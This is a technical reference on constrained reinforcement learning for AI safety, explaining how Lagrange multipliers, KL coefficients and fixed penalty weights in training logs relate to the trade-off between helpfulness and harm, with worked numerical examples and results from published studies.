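# Reading Lagrange multipliers, KL coefficients and penalty weights as a record of reward-harm tradeoffs

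## How harm penalties enter training and what an exchange rate could mean

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces an action or a response, a scoring rule gives it a number, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A score for success at the task leaves out the harm that a successful output can do, so many training methods subtract a weighted penalty for harm, a weighted penalty for drift from an earlier version of the model, or both. Some of these weights stay fixed throughout a training run and others change. Training software can log all of them.

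A harm weight of two takes two units off the training score for each unit of harm, but the finished system will not necessarily give up two units of task success to avoid one unit of harm. Whether it does depends on how the weight got its value, what the training code did with it, and which trade-offs the task offered. If the weight does match the system's trade-offs, it can help show how a developer balanced usefulness against safety, and reading it from a log takes much less work than testing the system.

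The running example is an assistant that can answer or decline a risky request. Such requests are often ambiguous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a user who asks for the electrical specifications of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The user could be preparing a fireworks display or planning an attack. Declining is safe but gives the fireworks technician no help.

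### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible response to each prompt. In the running example, the policy is one number per request, the probability of answering.

Training tries to raise a number called reward, which here stands for helpfulness. A second number, called cost, stands for harm. A simulated environment can supply both. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of robot navigation tasks, the robot earns reward for completing its task and incurs cost whenever it runs into clutter. No environment supplies a number for the harm in a paragraph of text, so in *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues trained one model to estimate reward and another to estimate cost. Crowdworkers compared responses to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness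 and harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels together trained the cost model. Because of the labels, harmful responses should have a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below zero. Cost in this sense is a model's estimate of what crowdworkers would judge harmful, which can differ from what is actually harmful.

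Average cost is the mean cost of a policy's responses to the training prompts. In tasks with many steps, cost is first summed over each episode. Dai and colleagues initially required every response to every prompt to stay on the harmless side of zero, but relaxed this to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter requirement. A policy can satisfy the average limit and still give some very harmful responses if enough harmless ones offset them.

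With R(π) for the average reward of a policy π, C(π) for its average cost and d for the cost limit, the constrained problem is:

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

In words: among all policies whose average cost is at most d, find the one with the highest average reward. The standard way to attack this problem folds the limit into the score. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

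The bracket is the overshoot, which is positive when average cost exceeds the limit and negative when it is below. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, converts overshoot into units of reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it, so λ rises when average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. ("How multipliers are updated and what their history records" covers important differences between update rules.) For any given λ, the term λ × d does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises R(π) − λ × C(π), and the limit affects behaviour only through λ.

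OpenAI explained constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer fixes the fine in advance and accepts the resulting collision rate, which may be high if trips pay well. With the constrained method, the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

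We can apply the same arithmetic to the assistant using invented figures. Suppose three kinds of request arrive equally often, and declining always scores zero on both reward and cost.

| Request | Reward for answering | Cost of answering | Reward per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to store fireworks at home | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| How to wire a firing circuit for a display | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| How to build a bomb | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |

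With the cost limit set at 1, the best policy gives priority to the questions that yield the most reward per unit of cost. It answers every storage question, which brings average cost to 0.5, and then a random half of the wiring questions, which brings it to 1. It declines everything else, and its average reward is 3.

### The numbers in a training log

A log from this kind of training can contain three sorts of weight, and they come about in different ways.

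A penalty coefficient is a weight on cost that developers set by hand and keep fixed. Dai and colleagues trained comparison models this way, scoring each response as reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, with seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that such a coefficient sets a trade-off but not the resulting level of harm. It also, in their words, "has no meaning on its own", since it only weighs one quantity against another and the two may have different units. If every output of the cost model were doubled, the same coefficient would produce twice the penalty.

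In the invented example, different coefficients can also produce the same behaviour. With a coefficient of 0.6, 1 or 1.9, the assistant does best to answer all storage and wiring questions and decline the rest, for an average cost of 1.5. The log would contain three different weights for one behaviour, and the average cost of 1.5 would not appear among the settings. Ramirez and colleagues worry about accountability here. A developer who wants a language model that never responds unsafely may penalise unsafe responses with a fixed coefficient and end up with a model that gives a few of them in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having recorded that tradeoff.

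Some fixed penalties apply only above a threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a fixed weight to the part of average cost that exceeds the threshold. Extra harm below the threshold adds no penalty, so over most of the range the weight is not a penalty per unit of harm.

A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, gets its value from training, though the developer chooses its starting value and the cost limit. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting λ at 1, 0.5 and 1. They set the limit on average cost at 0 in the first round and at −3, well inside the harmless side of their scale, in the other two. λ then changed with the measured cost. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the popular interpretation of the result, calling the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

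For the invented assistant with a limit of 1, the multiplier that fits is 2. At that value, answering a wiring question has a net value of zero (6 − 2 × 3 = 0), so answering half of them is as good as answering all or none. With a slightly lower multiplier, the assistant would do best to answer every wiring question, which would break the limit. With a slightly higher one, it would do best to answer none, which would leave half of its allowance unused. The multiplier therefore provides information about the limit and the task that a hand-set coefficient need not provide.

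The remaining weight, the KL coefficient β, multiplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, not a measure of harm. The divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Each possible outcome contributes its probability under the trained policy times the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its probability under the reference policy, and the divergence is the sum of these contributions. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) writes the divergence as a sum of this form.

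With two outcomes the calculation is short. Suppose the reference policy answers a wiring question half the time and the trained policy answers it 10% of the time:

KL = 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368

With β at 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, training subtracts about 0.037 from the score. If the trained policy instead answers 90% of the time, the divergence is again 0.368 and the penalty is the same, although one assistant has become much more cautious and the other much less cautious. The penalty is larger when training makes a rare response common. If the reference policy answers only 1% of the time and the trained policy answers half the time, the divergence is about 1.61.

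*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". The purpose is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model had training data and where the language is known to be reasonable. When β = 0, the objective depends only on expected reward, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the base model had.

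Penalties for harm and for drift can sit in one objective. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from such a problem for a language model, and in the notation used here its Lagrangian is:

R(π) − β × KL(π, reference) − λ × (C(π) − d)

They then leave the model's weights frozen, estimate λ on a small set of prompts and use it to choose among sampled responses. Such a multiplier would not appear in a training log, although it affects which responses users receive.

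The symbol λ in a training log is also an unreliable guide, because papers use it for different quantities. In Dai and colleagues' work, it is a multiplier that training adjusts, while in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* it is a fixed penalty weight. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) uses λ with a subscript for its KL coefficient, which rises and then decays to zero on a preset schedule, so its logged value would change considerably without reflecting anything about harm. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, λ is a Lagrange multiplier in the technical sense, but it enforces the constraint that probabilities add up to one.

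Some systems have no penalty weight to log. Yuan and colleagues describe the training OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores each response for helpfulness and another scores it for safety, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A response with helpfulness 0.8 and safety 0.4 gets a reward of 0.32, and so does a perfectly safe response with helpfulness 0.32. The product implies an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, but the rate varies from response to response, so no single coefficient can express it.

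### What "exchange rate" can mean

The exchange rate between task success and harm can refer to any of three quantities. The most accessible is the logged coefficient, which is either the fixed weight or the value of λ at some point in training. It describes the training set-up, in units of reward per unit of cost. It may differ from the weight applied in the update, because training code often rescales terms before updating the model's parameters ("From the logged coefficient to the weight applied in the update").

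An exchange rate could also be a fact about the task, namely the slope of the trade-off curve, which gives the best average reward attainable at each level of average cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this curve the Pareto frontier and use its slope to describe how restrictive a limit is. The steeper the curve, the more reward is lost when the limit is tightened slightly. For the invented assistant, the slope is 4 while storage questions use up the allowance, 2 through the wiring questions and 0.5 through the bomb questions. At a limit of 1 the slope is 2, so raising the limit to 1.1 lets the assistant answer another tenth of the wiring questions and raises average reward from 3 to 3.2.

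Economists call this slope a shadow price, meaning the gain in the objective from loosening a limit by one small unit. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the gain is measured in reward minus that penalty. Several authors interpret their multipliers this way. Chittepu and colleagues call the optimal λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". *CLAUSE* (2025) studies an agent that searches a knowledge graph under separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens. It interprets each multiplier as the accuracy the agent would gain from one more unit of the corresponding budget. "When a Lagrange multiplier equals the price of a stricter harm limit" gives the proof and its conditions.

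A shadow price depends on the limit. If the assistant's limit is tightened from 1 to 0.25, the shadow price doubles to 4, although the value anyone places on avoiding harm may not have changed. The price rises because the remaining ways to reduce harm give up more reward. A hand-set coefficient may not match any slope on the curve. With a coefficient of 1, the assistant settles at an average cost of 1.5, where the curve bends. Lowering the cost from there would lose 2 units of reward per unit of cost, and raising it would gain 0.5, but the logged coefficient is 1.

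The realised exchange rate is the rate at which the finished system gives up task success to avoid harm, as measured from its behaviour. Evaluators could find it without a training log by sending the assistant requests that vary in usefulness and danger and looking for the point where it switches from answering to declining. If it declines requests that offer less than 3 units of help per unit of harm, its realised exchange rate is 3, even if the final multiplier and the shadow price in training were both 2. The rates may differ because training stopped short of the best policy, users send requests unlike the training prompts, or the cost model misjudged harm. The evaluators' units of help and harm may also differ from those of the reward and cost models, in which case the 3 and the 2 are not yet comparable.

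The rest of this reference is about when we can infer the shadow price or the realised exchange rate from a logged coefficient. We can work out much of the coefficient's link to the shadow price mathematically, given assumptions about the task and the training. To link it to the realised exchange rate, we also need evidence from the finished system.

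## When a Lagrange multiplier equals the price of a stricter harm limit

The optimal Lagrange multiplier equals the shadow price when the problem is convex and strictly feasible. The short proof shows what each condition contributes.

### Why the multiplier is a slope

The training objective J(π) is either average reward or average reward minus the KL penalty. V(d) is the highest J that any policy can reach with an average cost of at most d. The shadow price at d is the slope of V at d.

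*Convex Optimization* defines the Lagrangian whether or not the problem is convex. The two conditions matter for reading its multiplier as a price.

Convexity means that mixing policies never does worse than averaging their results. The invented assistant from the previous section can reach a reward of 2 at an average cost of 0.5, or a reward of 4 at an average cost of 1.5. Following each policy half the time gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 1. This still holds with a KL penalty, because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of the two divergences. The best policy at any limit is therefore at least as good as any mixture of the best policies at a tighter and a looser limit that meets that limit on average, so V can flatten as d grows but cannot steepen. The argument assumes that every mixture is available as a policy, which a neural network does not guarantee (see "Where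 nonconvexity breaks the reading").

Strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, requires at least one policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, observe that such a policy is easy to find if usefulness does not matter, since a model can refuse anything potentially unsafe. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give a way to check the condition. It holds if the policy that always gives the response with the lowest estimated cost has an average cost that stays below the limit after a valid margin for estimation error is added.

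Under these conditions there is a multiplier λ* for which the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best value of the constrained problem:

max over π of [J(π) − λ* × (C(π) − d)] = V(d)

In words, a charge of λ* per unit of overshoot, with a matching credit for unused allowance, leaves the best attainable score where the hard limit left it. Now change the limit to d′ and let π′ be the best policy under the new limit. Its score in the old Lagrangian cannot exceed the maximum, and its cost is at most d′, so:

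V(d) ≥ J(π′) − λ* × (C(π′) − d) ≥ V(d′) − λ* × (d′ − d)

Rearranging gives:

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ* × (d′ − d)

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the curve at d and never falls below it. Where the curve is smooth, only the tangent has this property, so λ* = V′(d). *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* uses the same tangent argument for minimisation, where the curve lies above the line. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves a version for machine learning, in which the optimal multiplier is a subgradient of the optimal value, meaning the slope of a line that touches a curve without crossing it.

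The best policy usually changes when the harm limit changes, but the formula for how fast reward falls as the limit tightens has no term for that change. The old policy already maximized the Lagrangian, so a small change to it has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian's value. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

The inequality also holds for large changes in the limit, but the multiplier then gives only a bound on the change in reward. At a limit of 1 the assistant's multiplier is 2, so tightening the limit to 0.25 must lower the reward by at least 1.5 units. The actual drop is 2. Loosening the limit to 2 can raise the reward by at most 2 units, and the actual rise is 1.25.

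Where the curve has a corner, a range of multipliers is optimal. The assistant's curve has a corner at a limit of 1.5, where every multiplier from 0.5 to 2 is optimal, so a log with a single final λ could contain any number in that range.

Strict feasibility keeps the price finite. Suppose some safe policy stays below the limit by a margin s. If the developer tightened the limit by s, that policy would still qualify, so the loss could not exceed the gap between the best policy's objective and the safe policy's. The inequality puts the loss at no less than λ* × s. Together they give the bound that Wachi and colleagues state:

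λ* ≤ (V(d) − J(safe policy)) / s

For the assistant at a limit of 1, declining everything earns no reward and leaves a margin of s = 1, so the multiplier can be at most 3. As the limit approaches the lowest harm any policy can achieve, s shrinks to zero and the bound disappears.

### What a multiplier of zero means

The same equation yields a rule called complementary slackness. The best constrained policy π* satisfies the limit, so its overshoot is zero or negative. If the overshoot were negative and λ* positive, the credit for unused allowance would lift the policy's Lagrangian score above V(d), which is the maximum. Hence:

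λ* × (C(π*) − d) = 0

At the optimum, either the policy's average cost equals the limit d or the multiplier is zero. A positive multiplier therefore means that the limit binds, holding average cost down to d.

A multiplier of zero means that loosening the limit would not improve the objective, but it does not mean that harm is unimportant or that the developer thought it was. With a limit of 6, the invented assistant answers every question, including how to build a bomb, at an average cost of 5.5, so the multiplier is zero. The multiplier would also be zero for an assistant whose most helpful responses all happened to be harmless. A reader of the log needs the limit and the average cost as well as λ to tell these cases apart.

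*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, applies the rule separately to each state the car can be in. It treats a state as safe if the multiplier is zero, on the boundary if it is positive and finite, and unsafe if it is infinite, which means no policy can satisfy the constraint from that state. In practice it counts a multiplier as infinite once it passes a chosen threshold. "Safe" means only inside the limit, so a state labelled safe can still be dangerous if the limit is too loose.

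### The formula for a language model

When the constrained problem for a language model includes a KL penalty, we can write down the best policy for any multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues solve this problem in three steps.

They begin by fixing λ and treating r − λc as a single net reward, where r and c are the reward and cost of one response y to one prompt x. The best policy is:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − λc) / β) / Z_λ(x)

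Each response starts with its probability under the reference policy, and the exponential factor raises or lowers it according to its net reward. Z_λ(x) is the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, take any rival policy q. For each prompt, its average net reward minus its KL penalty equals:

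β × ln Z_λ(x) − β × KL(q, π_λ)

Only the last term depends on q. It is never positive, and it is zero only when q is the same as π_λ.

Putting the best policy back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, the highest value the Lagrangian can take for each λ:

g(λ) = β × (average over prompts of ln Z_λ(x)) + λ × d

The optimal multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises g. A search over all policies has become a search over one number.

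The derivatives of g then show how to carry out that search:

g′(λ) = d − C(π_λ)

g″(λ) = (average over prompts of the variance of cost under π_λ) / β

The first derivative is the limit minus the expected cost. If it is zero at some positive λ, the policy at that λ exactly meets the limit. If it is zero or positive at λ = 0, the limit does not bind and λ* is zero. Because variance is never negative, the second derivative is never negative, and expected cost never rises as λ rises. A program can therefore find λ* by trying a value, checking whether expected cost is above or below the limit, and halving the range of candidates each time.

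*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same dual function and shows when its minimiser is unique. With one strictly feasible constraint, the minimiser is unique unless the harm measure depends only on the prompt, in which case no choice of response could change it. With several harm measures, uniqueness also requires that none duplicate a combination of the others. If a developer entered the same measure and limit twice, only the sum of the two multipliers would have a definite value, and the logged values could divide that sum in any way.

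All of this requires re-optimising the policy for each λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the case where the policy is held fixed. The multiplier's objective is then λ × (d − c), where c is the policy's average cost. This is linear in λ, so its exact minimiser jumps from zero to the highest permitted value as the cost crosses the limit. Neither value is the price of a stricter limit.

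### A worked example: answer or refuse

Suppose an assistant always faces the same risky question and has two possible responses. A helpful but harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a harm score of 1, and a refusal scores zero on both. The reference policy gives each response half the time. If the trained policy answers with probability p, its average reward and average harm score are both p.

The reference odds of answering are 1 to 1, so the formula for the best policy gives:

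p / (1 − p) = exp((1 − λ) / β)

A cost limit of 0.2 requires p = 0.2, or odds of 0.25. The multiplier is then λ* = 1 − β × ln(0.25), which is 2.386 when β = 1 and 1.139 when β = 0.1.

| KL coefficient β | Cost limit d | Share of questions answered | Optimal multiplier λ* | Reward given up per unit of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 2.386 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 1.139 | 1 |
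| 1 | 0.8 | 73.1% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.861 | 1 |

At a limit of 0.2, the two assistants behave identically, and each gives up one unit of reward for each unit of harm it avoids. One multiplier is still more than twice the other because of the KL penalty. The limit pushes the policy from the reference rate of 50% down to 20%, and the objective penalizes that movement. Loosening the limit would bring a little more reward and also reduce the KL penalty by letting the policy move back towards the reference. The multiplier includes both gains. With β = 1, the 2.386 consists of 1 for reward and 1.386 for the smaller KL penalty.

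A small change in the limit confirms this. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.21 raises average reward by 0.01 and lowers the KL divergence from 0.1927 to 0.1792. With β = 1, the objective rises by 0.02355, or 2.355 per unit of d. With β = 0.1, it rises by 0.01136, or 1.136 per unit. Both rates are slightly below the multipliers because the objective rises more slowly as d increases. With a step of 0.001 and β = 1, the rate is 2.383.

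At a limit of 0.8, the KL coefficient β also determines whether the limit binds. With β = 1, the KL penalty keeps the policy so near the reference that the assistant would answer only 73.1% of the time without any limit, so the multiplier is zero. With β = 0.1, it would answer 99.995% of the time, so the limit binds and the multiplier is 0.861. The multiplier is less than 1 because loosening the limit would move the policy further from the reference, and the increase in the KL penalty would cancel part of the added reward.

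A developer who has logged average KL as well as λ can separate the two parts of the price. Comparing two runs with slightly different binding limits gives the change in KL divergence per unit of cost. Multiplying that change by β and adding the result to λ gives the price in reward alone. In the example with β = 1, this price is 2.386 − 1.386 = 1.

Dividing the multiplier by β does not show how the policy behaves either. Wachi and colleagues show that the best constrained policy is the best reward-only policy, adjusted by a safety factor whose strength is λ*/β. The two runs with a limit of 0.2 behave the same, although this ratio is 2.386 in the first and 11.39 in the second. The reward-only policy answers 73.1% of the time in the first run and almost always in the second, so the second needs a stronger adjustment to reach the same behaviour.

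The KL coefficient also determines how precisely someone must know λ to predict behaviour. If λ is 0.1 too low at a limit of 0.2, the assistant with β = 1 answers 21.6% of the time instead of 20%, and the assistant with β = 0.1 answers 40.5% of the time.

### Prices estimated for real models

Language models have too many possible responses to calculate the dual function exactly, but researchers can estimate it from samples. Huang and colleagues did this to choose the multiplier before training. They measured safety as the negative of the score from Dai and colleagues' cost model. Their constraint requires a minimum gain in average safety over the reference policy, so raising that minimum corresponds to lowering the cost limit.

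They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a version of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and scored each response for reward and safety. For each of eight safety requirements, they found the λ that minimised the estimated dual function. They then trained a separate model with each λ, keeping β at 0.1, and measured each model's gain in safety on test prompts.

| Multiplier λ | Predicted gain in safety | Measured gain (95% interval) |
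|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.0 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The multiplier rises with the requirement, as the theory predicts. Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the trained model was safer than predicted. This is good evidence that the formula, which assumes an ideal policy, can describe a real trained network, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model and one harm measure.

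In the first row, the multiplier was positive although the requirement allowed the model to become less safe than the reference. Training for reward alone would have made the model even less safe. So a positive multiplier shows that the limit restrained training, but the model may still have become more harmful than the reference.

If the predictions are accurate, we can also use the multipliers to estimate the loss from a large change. Raising the requirement by 1.62, from 1.20 to 2.82, raises the multiplier from 0.50 to 0.75. The objective, including the KL penalty, must therefore fall by between 0.81 and about 1.22 units.

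Some methods need the optimal multiplier but do not calculate it. Wachi and colleagues train a model for reward first and then for safety, with λ as an input to the second stage. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that this requires knowing the optimal λ in advance, and that the method's theoretical guarantee weakens without bound as the chosen λ moves away from the optimal one. Unless someone has checked the chosen λ against a harm limit, we should read it as a hand-set penalty coefficient.

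Chittepu and colleagues estimated the multiplier λ for two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, each frozen after basic instruction training. They generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and found λ by binary search. To allow for differences between these prompts and real use (see "One multiplier for many situations, and what happens when the situations change"), they resampled the calibration data 10,000 times and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting estimates. At test time, the system generated 20 responses to each prompt and returned the one with the highest r − λc.

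This gave a multiplier of 0.6 for Llama, with a cost limit of −4, and 2.0 for Qwen, with a limit of 0.8. The higher figure for Qwen is not evidence that anyone cared more about harm in that model. The researchers set a looser limit for Qwen because its starting policy was more harmful. They also varied the limit for Llama:

| Cost limit | Multiplier λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
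| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No policy meets the limit | – |

The first two rows show complementary slackness. Choosing responses for reward alone already gives an average cost of −3.503, so both limits have a multiplier of zero even though one is a unit stricter. Near the bottom of the table, the multiplier grows more than tenfold while average cost falls by only 0.143. The multiplier reaches 17.373 because the limit is close to the lowest cost this model can reach by choosing among its own responses. Someone who saw only that number might mistake it for an extreme aversion to harm.

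These multipliers are probably somewhat higher than the true shadow prices. At a limit of −3.50, reward-only selection already satisfies the limit, so the exact multiplier for the measured costs would be zero, not 0.066. In every other row with a positive multiplier, the measured cost is also below the limit. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a multiplier of about 0.42, rather than the table's 0.605, would have brought measured cost to −4. The method takes a high percentile, which raises the estimate by design, and picking the best of 20 responses only approximates the policy in the formula.

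The number of samples matters too. Huang and colleagues found that their estimates were too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict requirements. A small sample may contain few safe responses, which would make safety seem to require giving up more reward than it does. Chittepu and colleagues used 20 per prompt, but their system also chose among 20 at test time, so the estimate may be better suited to that system than to the underlying model. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But their error bound contains the factor exp(4m/β), where m is an upper bound on the size of r − λc. With m = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor exceeds 10¹⁷, so the bound is too loose to give a useful margin of error for a calibration set of this size.

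A cost limit also needs a fixed zero point. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes the average score but not the comparison between any two responses to the same prompt. A model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank responses by harm, but its training doesn't determine what an average of −4 means. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to give their cost model a meaningful zero, whereas Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons alone. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting their limit on improvement over the reference policy, so the added constants cancel. If the zero point moves but the written limit stays the same, the actual limit changes, and the multiplier generally changes too.

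Even an exact price is measured in the units of the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues tested Llama on 1,024 prompts with multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. According to separate reward and cost models, a multiplier of zero gave very harmful responses, and going from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed across the three settings. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing the two qualities, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but the trade-off is still large on the scoring models' scales and almost invisible in GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

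## How multipliers are updated and what their history records

The multipliers in the previous section came from solving for the best λ directly. Most constrained training instead adjusts λ gradually, which takes less computation. After each batch, the program compares the measured average cost with the limit, moves λ a little, and then updates the policy using the new λ. The logged value therefore depends on the whole course of the run. It equals the marginal reward given up by tightening the limit only under conditions that a reader cannot confirm from the λ curve alone.

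### A running total of overshoot

The standard rule adds a fixed fraction of the overshoot to λ and replaces any negative result with zero:

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η × (C − d))

Here C is the current policy's measured average cost and η is the step size. The rule is called projected gradient ascent. The overshoot C − d is the slope of the penalty with respect to λ, and the projection sets negative values of λ to zero.

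As long as λ stays above zero, applying the rule T times gives:

λ_T = λ_0 + η × (sum of the overshoots so far)

The logged multiplier λ is its starting value plus the step size times the net overshoot, so steps with cost below the limit lower it. If λ falls to zero, its later values depend only on the overshoot since then.

For the invented assistant, the logged multiplier can differ from the price. At a cost limit of 1, the price is 2, but every multiplier between 0.5 and 2 gives the same best policy, which overshoots the limit by 0.5. Suppose two runs start with λ = 1 and always find the best policy, but use step sizes of 0.01 and 0.015. After 100 steps, each has a net overshoot of 50, so their multipliers are 1.5 and 1.75, even though the two assistants behave identically.

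If both runs continue, both multipliers reach 2, the first after 100 units of net overshoot and the second after about 67. A smaller step size therefore means more harmful output during training before the multiplier reaches the same value.

### Other update rules

Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (C − d)

Under this rule, λ stays positive without projection. For small steps, λ changes by about α × λ² × overshoot, so the same overshoot moves a large multiplier much more than a small one. The running total of overshoots is now recorded in 1/λ, which falls by about α times each overshoot. Starting from λ = 1 with α = 0.01, a net overshoot of 50 raises λ to about 2, but a net overshoot of −50 lowers it only to about 0.67. When the limit does not bind, λ shrinks slowly and never reaches zero, so a small positive value at the end of such a run may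 be left over from the starting value.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated λ as the control signal in a feedback system, like the setting of a heater under a thermostat. Engineers call the standard rule integral control because it responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term and a derivative term, which gives PID control:

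λ = max(0, K_P × overshoot + K_I × running total + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term raises λ as soon as cost exceeds the limit, and the derivative term raises it whenever cost is climbing, even below the limit. Both terms vanish once cost settles at the limit, leaving only the running total. Before then, the logged λ combines all three. The SafePO software library, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released with *Safety-Gymnasium*, can log the three terms separately, so a reader can subtract the two temporary ones. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, with the standard and PID rules as special cases.

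*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running total of overshoots grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted moving average of recent overshoots. If cost stays at the limit, the average and λ both decay to zero, so λ can remain positive only if the policy keeps exceeding the limit. Dai and colleagues also used a moving average, but they applied it to the cost estimate and still accumulated the result, so it only smooths and delays λ's response.

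*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calculates λ afresh from each batch of trajectories. Unless λ reaches zero or its cap, it equals a strength setting times this sum:

average cost + weighted average cost − limit

The weighted average gives more weight to trajectories that score well after the penalty, so λ can be positive while average cost is below the limit, whereas under the standard rule a positive λ would be a sign that the limit is binding. The settled λ equals the optimal multiplier if the strength setting has one particular value, but calculating that value requires knowing the optimal multiplier.

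The table applies several rules to the invented assistant. In every row, the accumulated or averaged part of λ starts at 1, and the assistant runs for 100 steps with a fixed policy and an average cost of 1.5.

| Update rule | Settings | Logged λ after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | η = 0.01 | 1.50 |
| Standard | η = 0.015 | 1.75 |
| Log-space | α = 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Proportional and integral | K_P = 0.4, K_I = 0.01 | 1.70 |
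| Proportional and moving average | K_P = 0.4, K_I = 2 | 1.20 |

### When the logged value becomes a price

Under the standard, log-space and PID update rules, the logged λ approximates the shadow price if the policy is close to the best one for the current λ, λ has settled, and the cost estimate is unbiased.

The first condition is easy to overlook because λ can look settled without it. Under the standard rule, λ stops changing whenever average cost equals the limit, however good or bad the policy is. If the policy stopped learning at exactly that cost, λ would stay at whatever value it had. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ can also drift away from the optimal value after starting there, because each iteration only partly optimises the policy. A developer can check the condition by freezing λ and continuing to train the policy. If reward minus λ times cost still rises noticeably, the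 policy was not yet optimised for that λ.

*RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), which trains a ride-hailing system, includes a curve of λ settling during training. λ climbs while service violations are frequent, then fluctuates around a stable level once the violation rate is close to the tolerated rate. The paper explains this by assuming that some policy meets the tolerance and that the learned policy's violation rate falls as λ rises. Under these assumptions, λ tends to rise when it is below a certain value and fall when it is above it.

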